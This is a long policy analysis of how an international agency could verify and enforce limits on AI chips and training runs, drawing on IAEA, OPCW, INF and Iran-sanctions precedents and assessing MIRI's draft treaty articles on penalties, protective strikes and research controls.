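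The inspectorates depended on their members for almost everything, including money, visas, flights and, in North Korea's case, satellite pictures. A body this dependent can hardly threaten anyone. But some of the dependence was unnecessary. Members of a chip treaty could pay their dues three years ahead, so that a late payment would not stop inspections while governments argued. The agency would still have no power to tax, and a state that stayed hostile could eventually leave it without the money to operate.

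### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

Nuclear inspectors can often find out what happened before they arrived. They dated North Korea's plutonium by its chemistry. In 2008 they found specks of processed uranium at a site in the Syrian desert where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor the year before, even though Syria had cleared the ruins. An AI training run, by contrast, leaves a file and some logs. The operator can copy the file elsewhere and delete the logs, and the run does not change the chips. A chip inspectorate would therefore need meters and secure records from the first day, because it could not reconstruct the past from physical samples.

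The lack of radiation from chips matters less for counting them. Missiles in a factory give off none either, and inspectors counted them with tape measures and X-rays. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, because they come in whole units with serial numbers. Plutonium sticks to pipes and measurement errors add up, so some of it can seem to be missing when it isn't. But chips are easier to smuggle than a missile like the SS-20, because a chip fits in a suitcase.

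Civilian use is a bigger problem, and the chemical industry is a better comparison for it than nuclear power. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. States do not have to declare ordinary stocks of chlorine, because people use it to purify water and make plastics. Assad's forces dropped cylinders of it on towns. Knowing where all of Syria's chlorine was would not have shown which of it was meant for weapons. AI chips raise the same difficulty, because their location does not show what they are being used for.

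The OPCW inspects ordinary chemical plants about 241 times a year. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to these inspections, so on average each could expect a visit about once in twenty years. Such infrequent visits are tolerable because making and storing enough nerve gas for a war takes time and special equipment, and inspectors can concentrate on the riskiest plants. Occasional visits would be almost useless at a large data centre, which is why MIRI's drafts provide for continuous monitoring. The nearest precedents are the resident inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna and the IAEA's cameras and near-constant presence at the largest nuclear plants, but governments accepted these at only a handful of sites.

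The comparison is weakest on speed. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little since 1945, so the IAEA can use the same threshold for decades, but the training limit would need constant revision. It took six years to get from the discoveries in Iraq to the Additional Protocol. If a chip treaty adapted as slowly while better methods cut the computation needed threefold each year, then after six years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had taken about 7 × 10^26 at the start, and the limit would not have changed. This is the best argument for letting a majority, or a small council, change the limits quickly, even though that would move the agency closer to being a government.

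The politics have changed as well. *International AI Institutions* warns that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much has changed since, and that states now tend to extend existing rules and bodies instead of founding new ones. The OPCW's unpaid budget and the end of New START fit that warning. But Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty only four years after some of the tensest months of the Cold War, so poor relations in 2026 don't rule out a treaty in 2030.

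For counting new chips, the INF Treaty is a much better model than the IAEA. It worked between the two strongest rivals of its time, needed no international staff and put inspectors at the factory gate. Most AI chips come from only two or three plants, so a few dozen American and Chinese inspectors could watch all the exits, if Taiwan agreed to let them in. Washington would want the same access to China's own chip factories. That would surely be an easier concession than the Soviet Union made when it let Americans stand outside a factory that made missiles aimed at the United States. But INF inspectors only had to identify missiles as they left the factory. A limit on training would require inspectors to monitor what owners did with their chips, every hour for the rest of each chip's life.

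## Who acts when a state breaks the agreement

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run can only report it. If a company broke the rules, a government can send the police to stop it. If the government itself broke them, other governments have to decide whether to punish it, and they often disagree.

### When the cheat is a company

Both of MIRI's designs rely on governments to punish offenders at home. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* also calls for national AI regulators that are independent of politicians and have the power to close projects and prosecute people.

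That independence is unlikely in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party. In November 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. Chinese regulators can be tough on a company when the leadership wants them to be, but they could hardly stop a project the leadership wanted. Local officials are another weak point, because economic growth helps their careers. In the 2010s, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution to protect local factories, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials might shield a local AI company in the same way.

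Foreign inspectors at the data centres would help against local cover-ups, and Beijing might even welcome them. They would be much less useful against a secret project run by the state. American regulators are more independent than Chinese ones, but probably not independent enough to stop a project that the president considered vital to national security.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

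When a government breaks nuclear rules, IAEA inspectors report to their Director General, who informs a board of 35 countries. The board votes on whether the country has broken its safeguards agreement and can then report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but it needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

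The inspectors' finding is mostly technical, but the two votes that follow it are political. The veto protects the five permanent members completely and their allies quite well, which is why Baruch wanted punishment that no veto could block in 1946. If a chip agreement used the same procedure, a finding against the United States or China would go no further than the Security Council.

The procedure has worked against weaker countries when the great powers agreed. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, and the Council passed a series of sanctions over the following years. The board reported Iran again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China voted against the referral.

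### Iran and the snapback

Between those two referrals, diplomats found a way round the veto. In 2015 Iran made a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, enough for a power station, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. This lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

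The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a "snapback". Any of the other parties could accuse Iran of a serious violation, and the UN Security Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old UN sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member that wanted them back could veto the resolution, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The snapback provision expired after ten years.

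The snapback could be used only against Iran. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. The other parties had no comparable way to penalise the Americans. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, but nearly every other Council member replied that it had lost that right by leaving.

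On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback only after the bombing, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the right to restore them expired.

Restoring the sanctions was easier than enforcing them. The UN was supposed to appoint a panel of experts to monitor them, but appointments need consensus, and the Security Council never agreed on any (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Russia argued that the Council resolution behind the deal had expired in October 2025 (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).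 The two countries also reject the committee that oversees the sanctions, which effectively blocks its work (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*).

The diplomats of 2015 prevented a veto from blocking one decision, but not the decisions that followed. A chip treaty could avoid this mistake by appointing its monitors in advance, for terms that nobody has to renew. Countries can also monitor sanctions without the UN, as several did for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring in 2024 (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026).

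### What the bombing did

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating and ended inspections at the bombed sites. Just before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by November 2026 they had been unable to check Iran's for seventeen months, and Iran had not said what had happened to the uranium.

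Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, shortly before the war. Inspectors were due there on the day the strikes began. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency still "does not know" exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) confirms that Iran has never let inspectors in.

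The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. After a ceasefire in April, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in June. It called for Iran's enriched uranium to be, at a minimum, diluted on site under IAEA supervision, and for the United States to end its sanctions. But the ceasefire broke down two weeks later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that economic relief would also have had to pass through a divided Security Council. This makes relief a less convincing reward for complying.

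By October the United States and Iran were both threatening to escalate. Trump has threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried nuclear site, but according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026), the giant air-blast bomb under discussion would probably not do it much damage. In November, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026), Trump suggested that diplomacy could still prevent another major round of fighting. Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss inspections while under threat of attack.

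The bombing therefore gave other countries more time but left them knowing much less. That may have been worth it if the uranium is under rubble, but not if Iran has moved it to a secret plant.

Bombing a data centre would have a similar drawback, since inspectors could lose track of any chips that survived. The attack might also come too late, because the owner could already have copied a finished model elsewhere. But most countries, though not China, would find it harder to recover than Iran has. Iran can build its own centrifuges, while a country that lost its AI chips would need new ones from the same few foreign factories.

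### Osirak

The argument over whether such strikes work goes back to 7 June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel claimed self-defence. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no penalty.

Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq never replaced the reactor and had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. A nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein might have kept Kuwait. Critics reply that Osirak was badly suited to making bombs, partly because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the attack and started a secret one because of it. This was the electromagnet programme that inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War.

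The strike closed off one route to a bomb, but it is much less clear whether it delayed Iraq overall, because Saddam might have started the secret programme anyway. The critics seem to have the stronger case, since the attack pushed the work out of the inspectors' sight, where it continued until the 1991 war stopped it. Syria, though, did not rebuild the suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. A strike on a data centre could have either result, depending on whether the country could start again in secret.

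### How large a penalty has to be

A small game shows why detecting violations is not enough. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a government, and racing while its rival holds back is worth 4. If the government races, others detect it with probability *p* and impose a loss of *L*. Racing is then worth 4 − *pL* on average, so a government whose rival holds back does better by holding back too only if *pL* is greater than 1.

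Even if inspectors catch every cheat, so that *p* is 1, the loss must be greater than 1. If the only penalty is a condemnation and some visa bans, a loss of 0.5, racing yields 3.5 and the government will race even though it knows it will be caught. With a loss of 10, inspectors need to catch only a little over one cheat in ten. Better inspection can make up for a modest penalty, but not for one that is too small or that nobody expects. If the Council would impose a loss of 4 but vetoes would stop it four times out of five, the expected loss is 0.8, which is too small even with perfect inspection.

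A penalty also deters cheating only if states that comply can expect to avoid it. If a complying state has a probability *f* of suffering the same loss, the condition becomes (*p* − *f*)*L* > 1. With a 90 percent chance of punishment for states that cheat, a 70 percent chance for states that comply, and a loss of 4, the result is again 0.8, which is too low to deter cheating. This is a reason to worry about attacks on countries that still admit inspectors, even when the inspectors have serious complaints, as with Iran.

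Between the United States and China, the most credible penalty is that the injured side starts racing again. Suppose each state gets 4 from cheating undetected, 3 if both comply and 2 if both race. Complying is then the better choice if the chance of detection is above 50 percent. This penalty requires no vote or military strike, and the injured side would want to carry it out. But it restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, and it works only if the injured side can still catch up.

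Short breakout times weaken both inspection and punishment. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a violation in each 30-day period, and a penalty matters only if it arrives before the state completes its breakout.

| Time the cheat needs | Chance of catching it in time if the penalty is immediate | Loss must exceed | Chance if the penalty takes 60 days | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
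| 180 days | 98% | 1.02 | 94% | 1.07 |
| 90 days | 88% | 1.14 | 50% | 2 |
| 30 days | 50% | 2 | 0% | No loss is enough |
| 7 days | 15% | 6.7 | 0% | No loss is enough |

Sixty days would be fast by nuclear standards. In 2025, more than three months passed between the IAEA board's finding against Iran and the return of sanctions. A large data centre can exceed MIRI's training limit in seven hours, though a run of that size should not produce superintelligence by itself. Whether sixty days is fast enough depends on how long a cheating state would need to build something dangerous, which nobody knows.

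Even a large enough penalty doesn't guarantee restraint, because each government must still trust the other to hold back.

### Articles XI and XII

MIRI tried to provide penalties in Articles XI and XII of its first draft treaty. Under Article XI, if the Executive Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the offender to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". The Council decides by majority, so no country has a veto.

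Giving up hardware is the best of these penalties, because it lengthens the offender's breakout time and doesn't hurt ordinary people much. But a government that has decided to race will not hand over its chips, so somebody would have to take or destroy them.

Article XII allows any member to take Protective Actions as a last resort if there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must keep the action proportionate, limit harm to civilians where practical, and not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. It must also publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop.

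The article applies to countries that never signed. MIRI thinks this is necessary because, Scher and colleagues estimate, a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They expect most countries to join voluntarily, and propose sanctioning those that do not and disrupting their AI projects if needed.

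The legal basis for such strikes is weak. MIRI relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and the UN Security Council rejected a similar claim from Israel in 1981. Members could agree among themselves to treat such strikes as lawful, but they can't give up another country's rights under the Charter. The draft also forbids members to retaliate against a proper Protective Action, but a nuclear power whose data centres had been attacked might not feel bound by that promise.

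The draft also leaves too much to the attacker, because a member can judge the evidence for itself and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. UN inspectors, who had returned the previous November, had found none and wanted more time. Article XII forbids regime change, but it would not stop a government from attacking a data centre on equally bad intelligence.

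### Sabotage without a treaty

Some people would rely on the threat of attack instead of an agency. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain complete dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. The three think the great powers are already more or less in this position, and that each will hold back because it expects the others to act.

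The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But a nuclear power can wait to retaliate until missiles are on their way. A state facing a rival's AI project has to attack before the project succeeds, on uncertain evidence. If it suspects that progress could suddenly speed up, it has a reason to attack even earlier. The rival then has a reason to hide its chips or put them underground, which makes the next warning harder to judge.

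In the game, this approach has a large *L*, but *p* depends on spies, and states may disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance. MIRI's treaty would give states a published limit and inspectors to check it. Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest clearer communication about escalation, building data centres away from cities, and possibly inspections, which would all help. But their threat is aimed at a state that pulls ahead, so it would not slow the leading states if they advanced towards superintelligence at the same pace. MIRI would regard that result as just as deadly.

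### Whose force it would be

Leaving force with states avoids a world government in Weber's sense, meaning one with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. The International Superintelligence Agency would have no army, and Article XII allows every member to act.

In practice, only a few countries could make much use of this right. The United States could destroy a data centre almost anywhere, and China could destroy one in much of Asia, but nobody could safely bomb a data centre in either country. Brazil would have the same legal right as the United States, but it would be far more likely to face a Protective Action than to carry one out. The strongest states would thus have a government's power to punish others while being almost immune to punishment themselves.

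Powerful states already have much of this power. Israel and the United States attacked Iran without an AI treaty or the Security Council's permission. A treaty that required evidence and a public explanation would restrain such attacks somewhat, but it would also make them look more legitimate, which could make them more common. The danger is greater under MIRI's second design, because the United States and China would write the rules and have most of the force to back them, and a small country they bombed would be little better off than if a world government had done it.

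The drafters could require an Executive Council vote before any military action. The vote could have the same 24-hour deadline that MIRI's first draft sets for decisions on training limits, which would do little harm unless the danger was hours away. If the strongest members obeyed the result, the Council would have a power over war that the UN Security Council has never reliably had, and would be closer to a government than MIRI intended. Even if they ignored it, the target would have had a day to admit inspectors.

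## Whether the remit can stay limited to hardware

Better training methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit in MIRI's drafts. The agency could respond by monitoring smaller and smaller groups of chips, eventually including the home computers Thiel warned about. Or it could try to stop research into those methods, which would extend its remit beyond hardware.

### How fast the limit would have to fall

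Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold a year. If so, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three to keep the same standard.

That threefold estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the fall at about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to 50-fold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a similar figure, a doubling of training efficiency every four and a half months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who worked on the threefold estimate, guesses tenfold once later stages of training are also counted,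 and thinks anything from twofold to 50-fold is plausible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts about 20-fold over the following year, despite the 60× in its title.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low-end estimate of about 1.6-fold a year, based on a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible on fixed data.

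| Yearly fall in computation needed | Limit after 1 year (H100s) | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the limit equals one good gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 10 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 8.8 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.8 years |
| 6-fold | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.8 years |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 1.4 years |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.00007 | 1 year |

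The last column counts a gaming card as a quarter of an H100. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. If the computation needed for a given result also fell threefold each year, the cost of doing what 16 H100s could do in 2025 would drop from $500,000 to about $8,400 in three years.

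Members could use up some of their safety margin before lowering the compute limit. If superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP today, the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP starts out a thousand times stricter than necessary. It would stay strict enough for a little over six years if the compute required fell threefold a year, three years if it fell tenfold a year, and about twenty months if it fell 60-fold a year. But nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so nobody knows how large the margin is.

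Algorithmic progress threatens a hardware limit because it reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability, but a cap on training might also prevent much of that progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains to the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help large training runs far more than small ones. For runs of about 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress may have cut the computation needed by a factor of only 20, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the improvement would have looked much smaller if computation had not grown.

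This is probably the best argument for a hardware-only agreement, but the evidence for it is weak. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the trend to 10^23. They also left out the effect of better data, which Ho thinks explains a large part of the gains. Gundlach's low figure isn't independent support, because Gundlach worked on both studies.

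The 60-fold estimate, one of the highest, has a different problem because it measures how quickly developers can match an ability that somebody has already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Ho mentions an early case in which the small model kept 97 percent of the large model's ability using 3 percent of its training computation. Distillation by itself can bring a small cluster up to the level of the best existing model but not much past it, and a halt would stop that level from rising. How reassuring this limit is depends on how dangerous the best existing model is.

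Some estimates are much higher, up to 900-fold a year, but they measure how fast the price of using a finished model falls. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), those prices also reflect cheaper hardware, companies' pricing, and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms accounted for about threefold. Cheaper use does not let a small cluster train a new model, so these price drops matter only if the agreement has to control what people do with models.

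Growth in computing capacity also makes a pause harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two rivals, one of them six months ahead, while each side's computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. Two years later it would need less than six, so the leader would have to monitor more closely and spend more doing it. In Gan's example, the pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the pause to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. The numbers are illustrative, but they support the production cap that MIRI's second design allows, which would slow the growth in computing capacity without taking the agency beyond hardware.

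### Banning the research

Articles VIII and IX of MIRI's proposal would restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think a long halt would fail without it. They worry about the steady fall in the computation AI needs, and about approaches other than today's, which might need far less hardware from the start.

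MIRI's first draft restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make the models more capable or efficient. It also restricts methods for training across scattered sites or on consumer hardware, research into AI beyond machine learning, and work on better AI chips. The second draft is narrower: it restricts work that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and expressly permits research on particular uses such as drug discovery.

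Under both drafts, a Research Controls division sorts restricted topics into two classes. Governments must monitor "controlled" research and let the division review it. They must stop "banned" research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish.

Under Article IX, each country sets up an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and takes reports of accidental discoveries. International officials check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work (and, in the first draft, where they are), and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so a broad definition of "neighbouring fields" would mean monitoring many more people.

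Inspectors could also enforce the research ban by checking the training runs that remain legal. Scher and colleagues suggest a list of approved methods for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A run that used an unknown method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Checking runs is much less intrusive than following people around, and it should probably come first. It would miss a small team working on ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that such a team would be hard to find.

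The procedure for reporting accidental discoveries has a serious flaw. Reports go to the Research Controls division, where every member has a representative, so a researcher who stumbled on a cheap way to build dangerous AI would be sending the method to staff from dozens of governments. The drafters could fix this by having the national agency report only that a discovery had occurred and what kind it was.

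| Mark | Articles VIII and IX, first draft |
|---|---|
| Binds states without consent | Yes: a Council majority can ban a line of research over a member's objection |
| Bars exit | Partly: a state that left could still face force over banned research |
| Commands persons directly | Partly: the agency interviews and tracks researchers, but governments punish them |
| Taxes | No |
| Holds armed force | Partly: members may use force against research aimed at superintelligence |
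| Widens its own remit | Partly: a majority can redefine restricted research, but changing the article's purpose needs every member |

The total is three out of six, the same as for MIRI's first design as a whole, so adding research controls doesn't change the score. This is a weakness of the test, which counts kinds of power but ignores what they apply to. It counts a ban on a company running 300 chips together, which is ordinary regulation, the same as a ban on a mathematician publishing a proof, which free countries rarely impose. In a footnote to their report, Scher and colleagues even suggest that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

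### What secrecy law has managed

The United States already treats some ideas as secret from the moment someone has them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making atomic weapons unless the government chose to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and it can include the work of a private citizen who has never seen a classified document.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article in March. In September a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with free speech.

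The rule has lasted eighty years without turning the United States into a police state, which supports MIRI's position. But *The Progressive* shows how hard it is to keep an idea secret once several people can work it out. Publication did little visible harm because a bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Once an efficient training method needed only a few ordinary chips, there would be no similar material barrier to using it.

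Encryption is a closer comparison, because it also consists of methods that anyone with a computer can use. American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the investigation in 1996, the year the government relaxed the rules. AI methods would be somewhat easier to control, since testing them properly takes more hardware than testing a cipher. Still, a Research Controls division would not answer to Congress or American courts, as American secrecy officials do.

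### Whether a ban would drive the work underground

The forum commenter who brought up drug prohibition thought a ban could make the problem worse. AI companies have so many chips that they don't pursue efficiency as hard as they could. If a ban took their chips away, everyone left in the field would have to get more out of fewer chips, much as cannabis growers bred stronger plants because these were easier to smuggle. A regulator can find a big company, but it would have much more trouble finding small groups all over the world that were improving the software around freely available models, and nobody could predict which of them would succeed.

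The cannabis comparison is weaker than it sounds. American cannabis got stronger under prohibition, from about 4 percent THC (its main active ingredient) in the mid-1990s to about 12 percent in the mid-2010s. But legal shops now commonly sell it at around 20 percent, so growers evidently had reasons besides prohibition to make it stronger. AI companies also have a reason to use computation more efficiently without a ban, because it is among their biggest costs, and every yearly fall in the table above happened without one.

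Illegal AI research would also lack the steady income that drug growers get from cash customers, because a hidden laboratory could hardly sell its model without giving itself away. The laboratory would lose most of the published work that small groups now learn from, including papers like Google's introducing the transformer. If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right, the laboratory would struggle to discover the methods that matter most, because their benefits appear only in large training runs.

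This reply works for small private groups but not for a secret government project, which needs no customers and can hide more chips. It also leaves a gap on the commenter's most specific worry. The first draft's definition of frontier methods excludes anything that doesn't change a model's internal numbers, "such as prompting", so someone who made an existing model far more capable by improving the software around it might break no rule. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary on the second draft that the ban should also cover advances in inference.

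### Publishing everything instead

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, would handle research almost the opposite way. Its July 2026 plan, *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The United States and China would put nearly all AI chips in sites open to each other's auditors, and AI companies would publish their research. If either government disliked something it saw, the two would discuss it and perhaps ban it.

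Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that if all research were open, rules would be almost trivial to enforce, because outsiders, including rival companies' researchers, could see the work. It concedes that companies would lose very valuable secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* adds that new algorithms would probably leak to covert projects. In the discussion under the plan, a critic wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. Another participant asked what secrecy would achieve if the US and Chinese governments both knew an extremely efficient method, since each could use it in secret.

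Openness is better for free speech but weakens the chip limits, because any method that saves computation becomes available to everyone. The plan can tolerate this because it is meant to be temporary. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) accepts that deals between distrustful governments become impossible once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, and that preventing this entirely could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". It favors finishing the safety research before such training becomes possible.

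*Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version that limits computing power instead of algorithms, which it says would be easier to enforce. One participant in the discussion thought something similar might provide a delay of 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That seems optimistic. If algorithmic progress reduced the computation needed 1.6-fold a year, the total reduction over 15 years would be about 1,150-fold, which a thousandfold safety margin could nearly absorb. At threefold a year, the reduction would be about 14 million-fold, far more than that margin could absorb.

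### Open models and AI researchers

A limit on training does not restrict models that already exist. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's second draft, considers what could close off the option of a halt. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because the developer could not prove to a rival government that every copy was gone.

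The largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold such a model, and MIRI's drafts leave clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. This limit spares small users from inspection, but it would also let anyone with half a million dollars run the largest open models unobserved. That is fine as long as those models are harmless. Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would still be a rule about hardware, but developers can compress models to fit in less memory.

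AI systems that do research are a bigger threat to a hardware-only deal, because they could look for more efficient methods without a new training run. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. According to IFP's summary of their letter, they said the companies were close to fully automating such research. The same month METR (2026), which tests AI systems, found many credible claims that AI was speeding up the search for better algorithms, but wrote that it was hard to tell by how much.

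If the employees are right, Article IX is already out of date, because officials can interview a few thousand people but not millions of copies of a model. Inspectors would have to monitor inference too. Barnett accepts that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective, and he recommends acting before such systems exist because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. As a MIRI researcher, he has an obvious interest in arguing for urgency, but the technical point doesn't depend on that. A hardware-only deal was more realistic in 2023 than it is now, and each release of a more capable open model makes it less realistic.

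### Whether international bodies outgrow their mandates

States may refuse to widen a remit even when there is technical pressure to do so. Political scientists mostly treat this as a problem of delegation. States give an agency a job, and its staff soon know more about the job than the states do and may want different things. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Darren Hawkins and colleagues, treats the agency's independence as something states can largely control through the terms they set. In *Rules for the World* (2004), however, Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue that international bureaucracies tend to expand because they have the authority to define problems and then offer themselves as the solution.

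The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, fits their argument. It opened in 1951 with 34 staff and a three-year mandate. The main refugee treaty then covered only people displaced by events before that year, but a 1967 protocol removed the cut-off date. The UN General Assembly kept renewing the agency's mandate and removed its time limit in 2003. UNHCR also took on people displaced inside their own countries and victims of some natural disasters. By 2024 it had around 20,000 staff.

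ABACC, the nuclear inspectorate that Argentina and Brazil share, has barely changed its remit since 1991. Both governments control it and lend it inspectors, so few people's careers depend on its growth. Its task also has a clear limit, since both countries know what counts as nuclear material. The UN refugee agency's task was harder to limit, because refugees kept arriving from places and crises that nobody had in mind when it began work in 1951.

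Two cases can't show how common expansion is. Many international bodies lose relevance instead. Julia Gray, a political scientist, found in 2018 that only about half of the regional economic organisations she studied were really functioning. Governments also approved UNHCR's growth, which never gave it an army or the power to tax. A chip agency would resemble ABACC in its politics, at least under MIRI's second design, but its subject would keep changing as UNHCR's did. That makes wider monitoring of computing quite likely and a world government much less likely.

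### Safeguards

An expiry date could help keep the remit limited, but its effect depends on who must agree to a renewal. UNHCR had an expiry date for more than fifty years and grew anyway, because a majority of the General Assembly could renew its mandate. The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001 because continuing them would have required a new agreement between both sides. MIRI's first draft provides for a review conference every three years, but the treaty continues whatever the conference concludes. The drafters could instead let the research powers lapse every three years unless every Council member renewed them, while chip counting continued. One member could then end the research controls at a dangerous moment, but it would have to do so openly.

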